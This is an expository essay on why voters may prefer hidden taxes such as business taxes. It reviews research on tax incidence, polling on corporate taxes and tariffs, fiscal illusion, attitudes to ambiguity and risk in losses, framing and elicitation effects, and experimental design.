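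Recent work tends to find that ordinary workers bear less of the burden. Gstrein, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Capitalists, Workers and Landlords*, studied more than 17,000 changes in German local business taxes. A one-percentage-point increase lowered wages by about 1%, commercial property prices by 2% and house prices by 1%. In their policy brief, *Rethinking Corporate Tax Incidence*, they conclude that firms and property owners bear most of the tax. Using French data, Margolin estimates that workers bear 29% by a standard formula, but only about half that after allowing for differences between firms and effects on the wider economy.

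Gale and Thorpe (2024) consider which workers bear the cost of corporate tax. Firms with unusually high profits share some of that money with their staff, and official models leave this out. In their main simulation, 60% of the corporate tax base consists of such profits, and half of these profits go to workers in the top quarter of the wage distribution. Taxing them therefore costs well-paid employees more than the official models imply and has little effect on low-paid employees.

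A household still has to compare this with what it would pay otherwise. A business tax looks better than a flat $1,000 levy to almost anyone without capital. But the alternative in the insurance experiment was a progressive income tax, which might take very little from a low earner. She could lose more from the business tax, through lower wages and higher prices. Self-interest better explains why people with large income tax bills and few investments would prefer the business tax, although Gale and Thorpe estimate that some of them would bear part of it too.

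### When it matters who owes the tax

Newer evidence makes it less clear that people are mistaken to prefer the employer's payroll tax. This had seemed the clearest case of a mistaken preference because, on the standard view, workers bear all of the tax whoever owes it. Benzarti (2024), in *Tax Incidence Anomalies*, reviews two decades of research and concludes that firms may bear most of the employer's share.

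Ideas about fairness in the workplace probably explain this. Two colleagues who do the same job expect the same wage, even if their employer owes more tax on one of them. Paying that person less could damage morale, which might cost the firm more than the tax. So a worker who wants her employer to owe the tax could be right about her own interests.

It is uncertain how far this applies to a general payroll tax. Much of the evidence comes from taxes that treat workers differently, for instance by exempting the young. A tax on everyone's wages creates no such inequality between colleagues, so an employer could give everybody a smaller raise. The argument is stronger for workers who already earn the minimum wage, because an employer can't lawfully recover the tax from their pay, though they may lose hours or their jobs.

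*On the Incidence Neutrality of Employer and Employees Social Contributions, Again* (Alemán-Pericón, Mimani and colleagues, 2026) challenges the standard view on different grounds, because a percentage tax on employers is not equivalent to the same percentage on workers. Suppose an employer spends a total of $60,000 on a worker. If the employer owes 20% of the wage, the wage is $50,000 and the tax is $10,000. If the worker owes 20%, the wage is $60,000, the tax is $12,000 and she keeps $48,000. In one of the paper's simulations, a 20% tax reduced employment by 6.23% when employers owed it and by 7.58% when workers did.

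Someone choosing between "employers pay 20%" and "workers pay 20%" has a good reason to choose the first. But the first is a smaller tax, and the puzzle is about taxes that raise the same amount. In the competitive version of the model, changing who owes the tax without changing employment also leaves revenue, take-home pay and labour costs the same. That reason therefore doesn't justify preferring the employer's version when both taxes raise the same revenue.

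The evidence on consumption taxes gives shoppers less reason to favour a tax on businesses. According to Benzarti, customers bear most of an increase in value-added tax, which shops collect, while firms keep most of the benefit of a cut. When France cut the tax on sit-down restaurants by nine percentage points, customers received about 13% of the benefit and restaurants about 55%.

Hiding a tax can even increase how much of it shoppers bear. *Shrouded Sin Taxes* (2024) models customers who notice only a fraction of the tax that a seller adds to the price. If they notice none of it, they buy as much as before, so the seller has no reason to lower the pre-tax price and customers bear the whole tax. This applies to taxes added at the till, not to a business tax already included in the shelf price.

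### What people believe about company taxes and tariffs

Many Americans say they know that companies pass on taxes. In a June 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters for the S Corporation Association (2026), a business lobby, 72% believed that consumers will pay higher prices if companies pay more tax, and 18% did not. The Heritage Foundation's *Updating the Tax System* (2017) reported that 87% of 1,017 registered voters agreed that customers ultimately pay corporate taxes, and about 77% agreed that workers do. Both organisations campaign for lower business taxes, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the true figures may be lower.

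Yet 63% of adults in an early-2025 Pew survey wanted to raise taxes on large businesses and corporations, according to InvestmentNews' *Majority of Americans agree on higher taxes for large corporations, higher-income households* (2025). If the 63% and the 72% applied to the same population, at least 35% of people would both want higher corporate taxes and expect to see them in prices. Some may think their share will be small, or want companies to pay anyway. Others may know about the price rises but not think of them when a pollster asks about taxes, as the isolation view suggests.

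Tariffs are a useful comparison because the evidence on who bears them is more one-sided. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Americans Really Think About Trade and Tariffs* cites a December 2025 estimate by Gita Gopinath and Brent Neiman that nearly 100% of recent US tariffs was passed through to import prices. Economists at the New York Federal Reserve and Columbia University found that American businesses and consumers bore 90% of the cost.

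Most Americans seem to have a rough idea of this. In a March 2026 survey of 1,529 US adults by the Angus Reid Institute (2026), 63% said Americans bear most of the cost of tariffs (56% named consumers and 7% businesses), and 13% named foreign companies or governments. Columbia Gorge News (2026) reports another March poll, with a sample of 2,659, in which 42% of voters thought American consumers mainly pay, 38% thought everyone involved in trade shares the cost, 12% named foreign countries and 8% named American businesses.

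In the Council on Foreign Relations' survey, however, about two in five people chose "a fee that foreigners pay" as the definition of a tariff. The samples and questions differ, but the gap suggests that some people give different answers about who hands over the money and who ends up poorer.

A Hoover Institution poll found that people who think foreign companies or governments are responsible for paying tariffs are much more likely to favour them. This is consistent with people choosing taxes based on who pays, though people who already support tariffs may also adopt the belief because it justifies their support.

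In *An Inverse-Ramsey Tax Rule*, Micheletto, Moore and colleagues (2025) model voters who each mistakenly think they are better than others at avoiding a tax by buying something else. Suppose a tax raises a product's price by 20% and everyone buys 31% less. If each voter thinks others will cut back by only 17%, she expects to pay 83% of the average bill, or $833 if she thinks the average is $1,000. In this model, voters may prefer a tax they can partly avoid to a fixed levy, even though the levy wastes less.

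Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, dismissed a cruder form of this idea. People said that a wine drinker could escape a £5 tax on wine by drinking £5 less of it. Mill replied that the drinker could equally pay a £5 income tax by drinking £5 less wine, so he had escaped nothing. The voters in Micheletto and colleagues' model avoid this mistake because they correctly count what they give up. They are wrong only about other people, and their votes are sensible given their beliefs, even though those beliefs can't all be true.

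### Who ought to pay

Someone might accept that a business tax will cost her more and still vote for it because she thinks it fairer. In a January 2026 survey of 8,512 US adults, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 60% were bothered a lot by the feeling that some corporations don't pay their fair share, and 61% by the same feeling about wealthy people. Only 41% were bothered a lot by the amount they paid themselves. *45% Say Large Corporations Pay Zero Taxes* (Napolitan News Service, 2026), which reports a May 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters, also shows strong suspicion of corporations.

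Stantcheva's *Understanding Tax Policy* similarly found, in large representative surveys, that support for income and estate taxes was most closely associated with people's views on fairness and the benefits of redistribution. The partisan split on corporate taxes also suggests that values matter. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans continue to favor raising taxes on corporations, higher-income households* (2025), a survey of 5,086 adults, found that 81% of Democrats and Democratic leaners wanted higher corporate taxes, compared with 43% of Republicans and Republican leaners. None of these surveys asked people to choose between a business tax and an income tax that raised the same amount.

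A fairness motive can take two forms, and facts about incidence matter to only one of them. A voter who wants rich owners to end up poorer should care whether they actually bear the tax. Another voter may think that companies have a duty to contribute to their workers' health insurance, even if wages fall as a result. The expected-utility calculation in the first example leaves out this duty because it counts only the household's own wealth, but caring about the duty is consistent with the axioms.

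The first motive doesn't easily explain choices in the insurance experiment, because the researchers counted the income tax as more redistributive. But they presented the business tax in the prompt as not progressive, which is debatable. If most of a corporate tax falls on capital, as CBO assumes, it may well take proportionally more from the rich. A participant who kept choosing the business tax because she wanted the rich to pay may therefore have understood its effects better than the prompt's description suggested.

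### Why a voter might not work it out

Suppose a voter would save $200 if the tax that costs her less were adopted, and there is one chance in a million that her vote decides the result. Finding out which tax that is would be worth a fiftieth of a cent to her. Economists call it *rational ignorance* when people don't learn something because learning it would take more effort than it's worth.

In *Tax Institutions and Individual Fiscal Choice*, the economist James Buchanan (1967) described how hard it is for voters to work out how much of a tax they bear. To estimate her share of a corporate tax, a voter has to predict how both companies and people will respond. A sales tax requires guesses about wages and prices throughout the economy, and even specialists disagreed about who bears it. Buchanan expected voters to stop learning well short of an economist's knowledge and rely on crude rules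 of thumb. The burden of an excise tax on one product is easier to estimate, since the simple guess that the price will rise by the amount of the tax is often about right.

Ignorance alone does not explain a preference for hidden taxes. Buchanan thought voters could greatly overestimate their share of a sales tax as easily as underestimate it. The explanation also needs a rule of thumb that favours hidden taxes, such as "whoever hands over the money pays". That rule saves effort, but it is very close to what the isolation view describes.

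Buchanan also gave a reason why a cautious person might like an uncertain tax. If shareholders bear the whole corporate tax, they pay more when their companies do well and less when they do badly. For example, a shareholder might be equally likely to have an income of $60,000 or $40,000. A tax of $2,000 in good years and nothing in bad years leaves her with $58,000 or $40,000, while a fixed tax of $1,000 leaves her with $59,000 or $39,000. If she has logarithmic utility, the uncertain tax is worth about $200 a year more to her than the fixed one, because she pays it when she can most easily spare the money. Few voters have incomes that depend this much on corporate profits.

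In another chapter, *The Fiscal Illusion*, Buchanan distinguished ignorance, in which a voter sees her options imperfectly, from illusion, in which she sees them falsely. He took the second idea from Amilcare Puviani, an Italian scholar who argued around 1900 that rulers arrange taxes so that people resist them less. The methods Puviani listed included splitting a large burden into many small taxes and using taxes whose final payer nobody can know. Buchanan thought that illusion could also make taxes seem heavier than they are. A progressive income tax might seem so if people think about the rate on their last dollar instead of their average rate. Some of the apparent preference for hidden taxes could therefore come from people overestimating visible ones.

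Buchanan did not consider voters irrational for being under an illusion about taxes, since they still choose consistently. This is a weaker standard than McCaffery and Baron's. A voter who always chooses the business tax because she thinks it costs her nothing meets Buchanan's standard, but she may contradict herself when a researcher describes the same tax differently.

Mill was less forgiving and called the English hostility to direct taxes "puerile". He thought people disliked "the act of paying" more than the payment. A tea drinker knew that the tax raised the price of tea, but knowing this had little effect on how he felt. Mill did grant indirect taxes one real advantage, convenience, because people pay them in small amounts when they are already spending money and can often choose when to buy.

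He also had doubts about the argument that direct taxes would make government thriftier. He expected it to lose force as people came to understand who bears indirect taxes. And while people still disliked visible taxes so much, he feared that relying on them alone could stop governments from paying for useful things or repaying their debts. (Whether visible taxes do make voters thriftier is a question for experiments with votes.)

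### The reply from prompting

McCaffery and Baron found that reminding people of something they already partly knew weakened their preference for the business tax. A preference based on settled beliefs or values should not change after such a reminder, so at least some people had not fully considered the tax when they first chose.

This reply works best against the claim that nobody who prefers a hidden tax is making a mistake. It doesn't show that people were mistaken if they kept their preference, or if they changed their minds because the prompt taught them something new.

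The reply also doesn't count against rational ignorance, because a voter who won't spend an evening studying tax incidence may still use a fact that a researcher gives her. Rational ignorance is less able to explain the spending-cut experiment, where people had already worked out the costs and then mostly ignored them. Beliefs about who bears a business tax can't explain that result, because the costs were part of the question.

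But nobody in that experiment was choosing a hidden tax. It therefore doesn't show how many people who prefer a business tax are failing to consider price rises they know about, and how many expect, perhaps correctly, that other people will pay most of the tax.

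## Does not knowing who pays make a tax more attractive?

People could like a business tax more when it is unclear who will pay, either because they overlook the price rises it causes or because they expect others to bear them. McCaffery and Baron's finding that people liked a tax more when the payer was uncertain therefore fits several explanations. People may want a chance to escape a loss, prefer unknown odds to known ones, hope that others will pay, or give up on a question that is too hard.

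### How uncertainty could help a tax

The household in the earlier example must choose between an income tax of $1,000 and a business tax that will cost it either $2,000 or nothing. If it is risk-seeking, as prospect theory predicts for likely losses, it prefers the business tax because it might pay nothing. Its preference is the same whether the government announced even odds or the household guessed them.

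A household with a taste for *ambiguity* prefers unknown odds to known ones, even when its best guess about the unknown odds is the same as the known odds. Announcing that the odds are exactly even would make the business tax less attractive to such a household.

When nobody knows the odds of paying a hidden tax, a hopeful household can believe that its own are low. McCaffery and Baron (2003) list wishful thinking and self-serving bias among common distortions in judgment. A little hope would be enough to reverse the household's preference, because at even odds it only slightly prefers the income tax. If hope is the reason, people should report a lower chance of paying than the facts support, and those who report the lowest chances should like the hidden tax most.

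Finally, people may make less effort to work out who bears a tax when this is hard to do, as rational ignorance would suggest. They may instead rely on the fact that a business pays it. In that case, a tax with a definite but hard-to-identify payer should be just as popular as one with a truly uncertain payer. People should also like both less once they have worked out their share.

McCaffery and Baron mention another advantage of such taxes, that they have no obvious opponents when nobody is sure who pays. This may help explain why corporate taxes survive in politics, but it concerns lobbying and can't explain the answers of people filling in a questionnaire on their own.

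### An Ellsberg urn for losses

Daniel Ellsberg proposed the standard test of attitudes to ambiguity in 1961. His version offered prizes, but the test also works for losses. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. You name a colour and choose an urn, and someone draws a ball from it. If the ball is your colour, you lose $2,000.

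If you don't mind which colour you name, you have no reason to think either is more common in the unknown urn. Your chance of losing is then 50% with both urns, so under the expected-utility rule you should be indifferent between them. If you prefer the known urn whichever colour you name, you are ambiguity averse, and if you always prefer the unknown urn, you are ambiguity seeking.

No probability can justify either pattern. Let *r* be the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn. If a person prefers that urn when red loses, she acts as if *r* is less than ½. If she also prefers it when black loses, she acts as if the chance of black, 1 − *r*, is less than ½, which would make *r* more than ½.

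Optimism can lead to the same choices as liking ambiguity for its own sake. An optimist who names red expects few red balls, and would have expected few black balls if she had named black. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to ask people how many balls of their named colour they expect.

A business tax lacks the symmetry of the urn. A household may have good reason to put its chance of paying at 30%, in which case its preference for the tax isn't evidence of its attitude to ambiguity.

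### Likely and unlikely losses

Trautmann and van de Kuilen surveyed the experiments in 2015. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, draw the following pattern from that literature:

| | Moderate chance | Small chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain | ambiguity averse | ambiguity seeking |
| Loss | ambiguity seeking | ambiguity averse |

This resembles prospect theory's pattern for known risks and similarly implies that people should prefer a tax whose payer is uncertain only when they have a substantial chance of bearing it.

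Studies disagree most about fairly likely losses, the case that matters here. According to *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency*, only a minority of these studies find ambiguity aversion. Some find that people are neutral, and others find that most people seek ambiguity. A comparison across countries found less ambiguity aversion for losses than for gains, but little sign that people seek ambiguity with either.

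Kocher and colleagues tested gains and losses with the same procedure. Each of their 501 participants received €20, which those in the loss groups could lose. Participants chose between two bags of 100 coloured chips, one with known odds and one with unknown odds. They had picked a personal colour before hearing any details, so they had no reason to suspect that the experimenters had filled the unknown bag against them.

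Next, participants compared the unknown bag with nine bags that had known, increasing chances of a loss. The point where a person switches from the known bags to the unknown one gives her *probability equivalent*, the known chance of losing that she considers as bad as the unknown one. If the unknown bag has two possible colours and her probability equivalent is 43%, she prefers the unknown bag to a known 50% chance of losing.

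| | Losing €20 with two possible colours (50%) | Losing €20 with ten possible colours (10%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the unknown bag | 48% of 73 people | 63% of 73 people |
| Close to neutral in the second task | 78% | 67% |
| Chose the unknown bag, among the others | 65% of 17 people | 28% of 25 people |
| Median probability equivalent, among the others | 43% | 15% |

People as a whole had no preference between the bags when a loss was likely. When a loss was unlikely, they chose the unknown bag significantly more often, contrary to the prediction. The predicted pattern appeared only when Kocher and colleagues left out people who were close to neutral.

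The effect could matter for the small group that did seek ambiguity. If a household treats an unknown chance of a $2,000 tax as 43% instead of 50%, it expects to lose $860 on average instead of $1,000. The aversion to ambiguity about unlikely losses is proportionally larger. A household that treats an unknown chance of a $10,000 bill as 15% instead of 10% expects to lose $1,500 on average instead of $1,000.

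The list of nine bags may have contributed to these results. For the likely loss, the list had five known chances below 50% and only three above, so careless answers would tend to look like ambiguity seeking. For the unlikely loss, it had three chances below 10% and five above, so careless answers would look like ambiguity aversion. Kocher and colleagues think the list is unlikely to explain the results, because people's initial choices between two bags showed the same pattern. For likely losses, though, only 11 of 17 people chose that way, which is not a statistically significant majority.

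Some people counted as neutral may also have had a mild preference, because the known chances rose in steps of five percentage points. A five-point change in the chance of a $2,000 bill is worth $100, ten times the amount by which the household in the first example preferred the income tax. A weak taste for ambiguity could therefore decide a close choice between taxes, but so could almost any other weak motive.

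People showed the clearest preference for unknown odds in a bet they would probably lose. With a 90% chance of losing €10 and a 10% chance of winning €10, 67% of 70 people chose the bag with unknown odds. This bet is a little like a tax that a household will almost certainly bear. But it also offered a small chance of winning, and earlier research suggests that people like ambiguity about unlikely gains.

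The published version, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018), confirms the usual aversion to ambiguity for moderately likely gains, so the procedure can detect attitudes to ambiguity. In the 2015 version, only 39% chose the unknown bag when they had an even chance of winning €20.

In two experiments, Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found stronger support for the fourfold pattern using movements in stock indices, a more natural source of uncertainty than bags. People sought ambiguity when losses were likely and avoided it when losses were unlikely. Stock indices are closer to a corporate tax because people can't work out the odds by counting chips, and they bring their own knowledge to the choice.

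The evidence makes it doubtful that a taste for ambiguity explains much of the hidden-tax preference. Most people in the bag experiment were close to neutral about ambiguity when a loss was likely. A taste for risk has better support, since participants in the same experiment took risks to avoid moderately likely losses with known odds, though not unlikely ones. Kocher and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's attitudes to risk and to ambiguity, so these are probably separate tastes.

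### A lottery worth less than its worst prize

Some experiments suggest that people dislike uncertainty so much that not knowing who pays should make a tax less popular. Uri Gneezy, John List and George Wu asked people in 2006 what they would pay for bookstore gift cards. On average, they offered $26.10 for a $50 card and $45.00 for a $100 card, but only $16.12 for a lottery with an even chance of either card, even though the worst outcome was the $50 card.

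Gneezy, List and Wu called this the *uncertainty effect*. It contradicts both expected utility theory and prospect theory, in which a gamble's value lies between those of its best and worst outcomes. Experienced baseball card traders also showed the effect, offering $52.72 for one card and $65.02 for a better one, but $34.09 for an even chance of either.

If the same thing happened with losses, people would consider an uncertain loss worse than losing the largest possible amount for certain. A household would then rather pay an income tax of $1,500 than face a business tax that costs it either $500 or $1,500. McCaffery and Baron found the opposite.

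Later research on the effect has been mixed. Ondřej Rydval and colleagues, and separately Gideon Keren and Martijn Willemsen, argued in 2009 that participants had misunderstood the lottery. Uri Simonsohn rewrote the instructions that same year and still found the effect, and several other teams later replicated it.

Later work cast doubt on whether uncertainty was the cause. Yang Yang, Joachim Vosgerau and George Loewenstein suggested in 2013 that people offer less for things that experimenters describe as lotteries or gambles because they suspect a bad deal. In 2018, Robert Mislavsky and Simonsohn himself proposed that strange and unexplained features of a transaction put people off. Having to buy a coin toss to get a gift card is odd, and people may pay less for that reason even if they don't mind the risk.

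If these explanations are right, the uncertainty effect has little relevance to hidden taxes, because a corporate tax is a familiar policy and nobody presents it as a lottery. The gift-card and baseball-card experiments also used things people wanted to have, so they don't show that people value an uncertain loss below its worst outcome. Researchers regularly find that people seek risk when losses are likely, which suggests the opposite.

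The dispute matters for designing tax experiments. If a researcher describes one tax as a coin toss and another as an ordinary business tax, participants may prefer the second because it sounds less strange, and the researcher could easily mistake this for a preference for unknown odds.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The experiments with bags, stock indices and gift cards did not involve taxes, and McCaffery and Baron's abstract on the uncertain-payer result mentions no measure of what people thought they would pay. So none of these studies can separate the four explanations. To do that, a researcher would need to hold people's expected share of the tax constant, vary what they know about who pays, and ask them what they believe.

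Participants could choose between an income tax of $1,000 and a business tax with the same average cost to them. Before learning what the letters meant, each person would join group A or group B. The researcher would then describe the business tax in one of four ways:

- **Certain burden:** it raises the prices that every household pays by $1,000 in total.
- **Hard-to-find burden:** it also costs each household $1,000, but people have to work this out from a table of wages and prices.
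- **Known odds:** it costs one group $2,000 per household and the other nothing, and the government will choose the group by lot.
- **Unknown odds:** it again costs one group $2,000 and the other nothing, but the government has not explained how it will choose.

Participants would also report their chance of paying, half of them before choosing a tax and half afterwards. The explanations predict different results:

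| Explanation | When the business tax gains support | Reported chance of paying with unknown odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taste for risk | when a certain burden becomes a gamble, whether or not people know the odds | about 50% |
| Taste for ambiguity | when the odds are unknown instead of even | about 50% |
| Hope | when the odds are unknown instead of even | below 50% |
| Less effort | when the burden is harder to work out, even if it is certain | about 50%, but asking first reduces support |

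Participants' beliefs would reveal hope even though no single answer is obviously wrong, since any one person can reasonably suspect that the government will choose the other group. But if members of both groups put their own chance of paying at 40% on average, they can't all be right, because one group must pay.

A further test would give people a 10% chance of a $10,000 bill instead of a 50% chance of a $2,000 bill. If the business tax gains support because people like risk or ambiguity, it should lose much of that support or become less popular than the income tax. If it gains support because people hope to avoid paying, there should be no such reversal, since they can tell themselves that they will escape an unlikely tax as easily as a likely one.

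The researcher could also give each participant the choice between two bags. If a taste for ambiguity drives the preference for an uncertain payer, the people who choose the unknown bag should be the ones who like the business tax more when the odds are unknown. A person's choice of bag is fairly stable, since 89% of people in the likely-loss treatment of Kocher and colleagues' experiment made the same choice when they faced it again later in the session.

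Paying participants for one randomly chosen decision could spoil this test. *Randomize at your own Risk* explains why with an example about prizes. If someone bets on an unknown event in one decision and against it in another, and a coin toss determines which decision counts, they have an even chance of winning whatever the true odds are. The paper notes that most experiments on ambiguity still use random payment, with varying success. A tax experiment could avoid the problem by keeping each person in the same group throughout, much as Kocher and colleagues kept each person's colour fixed.

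Suppose 78% of people are neutral and split evenly, while 65% of the rest prefer unknown odds, as in the likely-loss treatment. Only about 53% would then choose unknown odds over known ones. With one choice per person, the experiment would need roughly 1,800 participants for an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split. McCaffery and Baron's samples were far smaller. Asking each person many questions makes a small effect easier to detect. Even so, if uncertainty about the payer made a conspicuous difference in samples that small, a taste for ambiguity as weak as the one in the bag experiment probably wasn't the main reason.

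## Does the preference depend on how the question is asked?

Of the motives that could attract people to a tax whose payer is uncertain, a taste for gambling with likely losses has the best experimental support. But people show that taste much more strongly under some methods than under others. It can change when researchers describe the same outcomes differently (a *framing effect*) or have people answer in a different way, such as naming a price instead of choosing (an *elicitation effect*). If the preference for hidden taxes rests on the same taste, it could depend just as much on how the question is asked.

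### A sure loss or an insurance premium

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1982), in *Response Mode, Framing, and Information-Processing Effects in Risk Assessment*, asked people to choose between a 25% chance of losing $200 and giving up $50 for certain. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) report that 80% preferred to gamble when the $50 was presented as a sure loss, but only 35% refused to pay it when it was presented as the price of insurance against the same risk.

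The average loss is $50 either way, and under prospect theory's formulas people should be almost indifferent at these odds, so it's not surprising that wording could affect their choices, though the size of the effect is. Hershey and Schoemaker (1980), in *Risk Taking and Problem Context in the Domain of Losses*, likewise found that people were more risk averse when a choice involved insurance than when they faced the same odds and amounts in a plain gamble.

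People may accept a premium more easily than a sure loss because the premium buys protection. But they don't necessarily think more carefully about insurance. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) found that changes in wording led consumers to make hypothetical insurance purchases that violated basic laws of probability and value.

A researcher could apply this to the household choosing between a $1,000 income tax and an even chance of losing $2,000 to a business tax. She could describe the income tax as a $1,000 payment that protects the household from the business tax. If people like the business tax because they want to gamble, this description should make the business tax much less popular, even though the amounts and odds are the same.

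McCaffery and Baron's insurance experiment did not test this. Both taxes paid for the same health or life insurance, so people could have seen either one as a premium, and neither tax insured anyone against the other. It is also unclear whether people think of a tax for insurance as a premium. In the earlier rating experiment, people preferred to pay for social security through a tax but for theft insurance directly.

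### Naming a sum or naming a chance

Researchers often measure attitudes to risk by finding the point at which a person is indifferent between a gamble and a sure amount. They can fix the gamble and ask for the sure amount, called the *certainty equivalent*. Or they can fix the sure amount and ask what probability would make the gamble equally good or bad, which gives the *probability equivalent*. A household could answer both kinds of question about taxes:

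| Method | What the researcher fixes | What the household names | Answer | Average loss from the gamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty equivalent | 50% chance of a $2,000 business tax | an equally bad income tax | $890 | $1,000 |
| Probability equivalent | $890 income tax | an equally bad chance of a $2,000 business tax | 40% | $800 |

In its first answer, the household treats an average loss of $1,000 as no worse than a sure loss of $890, so it seems to like risk. In its second, it treats an average loss of only $800 as just as bad as the sure $890, so it seems to dislike risk. A consistent household would have answered 50% to the second question, since its first answer had made a 50% chance of the larger tax and a sure tax of $890 equally bad.

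Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, gave people linked questions of this kind, in both orders, for gains and for losses. They found serious inconsistencies in all four of their experiments. Expected utility theory can't explain these inconsistencies. Prospect theory can't either if the reference point stays fixed, because someone who distorts a 50% chance should distort it the same way both times. Random errors can produce a bias, but not the pattern that Hershey and Schoemaker found.

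Their preferred explanation is that the reference point moves. When the researcher fixes a sure loss of $1,000, people may start to treat that loss as given. Escaping the business tax then feels like gaining $1,000, and paying it feels like losing a further $1,000. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains and people don't distort probabilities, the gamble is acceptable only when the chance of paying is below about 31%. When the researcher fixes the gamble instead, both taxes remain losses, so loss aversion cancels out and people are more willing to take the risk.

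Older studies fit this explanation. Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, sorted published utility curves by the method used to elicit them. For losses, 16 of the 17 curves from certainty equivalents were risk seeking, while nine of the 11 from probability equivalents were risk averse. The gap is very large, but the curves came from different people in different studies, so the method isn't the only possible reason for it.

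Sprenger (2010), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, made a cleaner comparison, though only with gains. He divided 136 students at random by session. One group compared a fixed gamble, such as an even chance of $30 or nothing, with a rising series of sure amounts. The other compared a fixed sure amount with gambles that had a rising chance of paying $30. The options were labelled A and B, with no mention of owning or trading anything. The first group was close to risk neutral, while people in the second were three to four times as likely to be risk averse. Sprenger got a similar result when the same people answered both kinds of question.

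Tversky and Kahneman based their 1992 estimates on certainty equivalents, the method that tends to make people look most willing to gamble with losses. Those estimates imply that a household would find an even chance of losing $2,000 as bad as a sure loss of $815 or $890. With probability equivalents, the same household might well have preferred the income tax.

### When people already pay the open tax

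A real proposal can also start from the sure loss. Suppose a household already pays the $1,000 income tax, and the government offers to replace it with the business tax. The household would then have an even chance of being $1,000 better or worse off than it is now.

Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, tested a much smaller bet of this form. Israeli students could win or lose 1,000 agoras, worth about $2.70, with equal probability. When asked whether they wanted to play, 32% accepted, but 49% of the same students took the bet when they had to choose between it and "0 with certainty". Both versions let people decline the bet, but only the first presents declining as leaving things as they are.

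Even this effect depended on the units. Another group saw the same sum as 10 sheqels instead of 1,000 agoras, and about half of them took the bet under either wording (53% and 52%). Ert and Erev also found that loss aversion was more likely to appear when:

- the real stakes were high
- people worked through many hard-to-calculate problems without learning the results
- the break-even bet came near the start of a list of increasingly attractive bets, rather than in the middle.

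Because a tax bill is a large sum, people may be more loss averse about it than about $2.70. If so, fewer people would probably support *replacing* an income tax with a business tax than would choose a business tax for a new programme. McCaffery and Baron asked how to raise money for insurance, which is more like funding a new programme. Their results may therefore overstate how many people would give up an open tax they already pay for a hidden one.

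### Paying for one answer out of many

Another problem is that when researchers pay people real money for every decision, early winnings can affect later choices. Someone who has already won $50 may become more willing to gamble. Researchers therefore often ask many questions and pay for one chosen at random. Each student in Sprenger's experiment made around 440 choices, only one of which counted for payment.

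Paying people for one question drawn at random works if they answer each question as though it were the only one. Economists also call this assumption *isolation*, but here researchers hope for it rather than regard it as a mistake. Suppose a session has four questions, one of which is a choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The draw then works like the first stage of Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage game. People who ignore the draw will mostly take the sure 3,000, but those who take it into account may prefer the gamble.

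In 1991, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested random payment by comparing people who faced one real choice with people who faced two and were paid for one of them, chosen at random. They rejected the idea that people treat the session as a single gamble, although their results left room for a weaker influence of one question on another. In 1998, they and Robin Cubitt found no reliable sign of such an influence. James Cox, Vjollca Sadiraj and Ulrich Schmidt later found that choices between the same gambles did vary with the payment method. Random payment therefore seems to approximate a single real choice reasonably well, while still affecting some people's answers.

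McCaffery and Baron paid participants a flat fee, so their results don't depend on the assumption that people treat each decision separately. An experiment that charged people real taxes would depend on it, unless each person made only one decision. If people are unusually prone to isolation when choosing taxes, basing payment on one randomly chosen decision should work rather well. But people who offset a tax on one screen against a tax on another would break the assumption, and a study of isolation needs to detect them.

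### Gambles with the risk taken out

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) raised the more basic doubt that answers to questions about gambles may not reveal a taste for risk at all. In his experiment, people valued sets of 100 boxes. For instance, 90 boxes might each contain a loss of $25 and the other ten nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random, giving a 90% chance of losing $25. In the "mirror" version, it opened every box and charged the average, a certain loss of $22.50.

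A mirror involves no risk, so anyone who values this one at anything other than a loss of $22.50 is making a mistake. Yet 184 people recruited online made nearly the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries. They treated likely losses as smaller than their average value and unlikely losses as larger, and did the opposite for gains. Oprea calculates that this pattern was 97% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, and loss aversion about 80% as strong. People who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to depart further from the average value with lotteries (a correlation of 0.62).

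Oprea concludes that people often value gambles badly because working out their value takes effort, and that they use similar shortcuts when there is no risk. Asking people to state a price instead of working down a list of sure amounts changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

This matters for hidden taxes because a business tax that raises many prices is a little like a mirror, in that its cost to a household may be certain but takes work to add up. If people make the same errors with these taxes, they should underestimate a tax that raises most of the prices they pay and overestimate one that raises only a few. They would then seem to gamble on some hidden taxes even if they had no wish to take risks.

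#### The dispute over confused participants

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues reanalysed Oprea's data in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* (2025) and argued that his participants were confused. Three-quarters of them made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts.

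On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn reports that 21% of people in Oprea's experiments gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Careless answers can also produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks a random value between $0 and $25 will pick $12.50 on average, which is too high for a 10% chance of $25 and too low for a 90% chance. Random answers about losses likewise understate likely losses and overstate unlikely ones.

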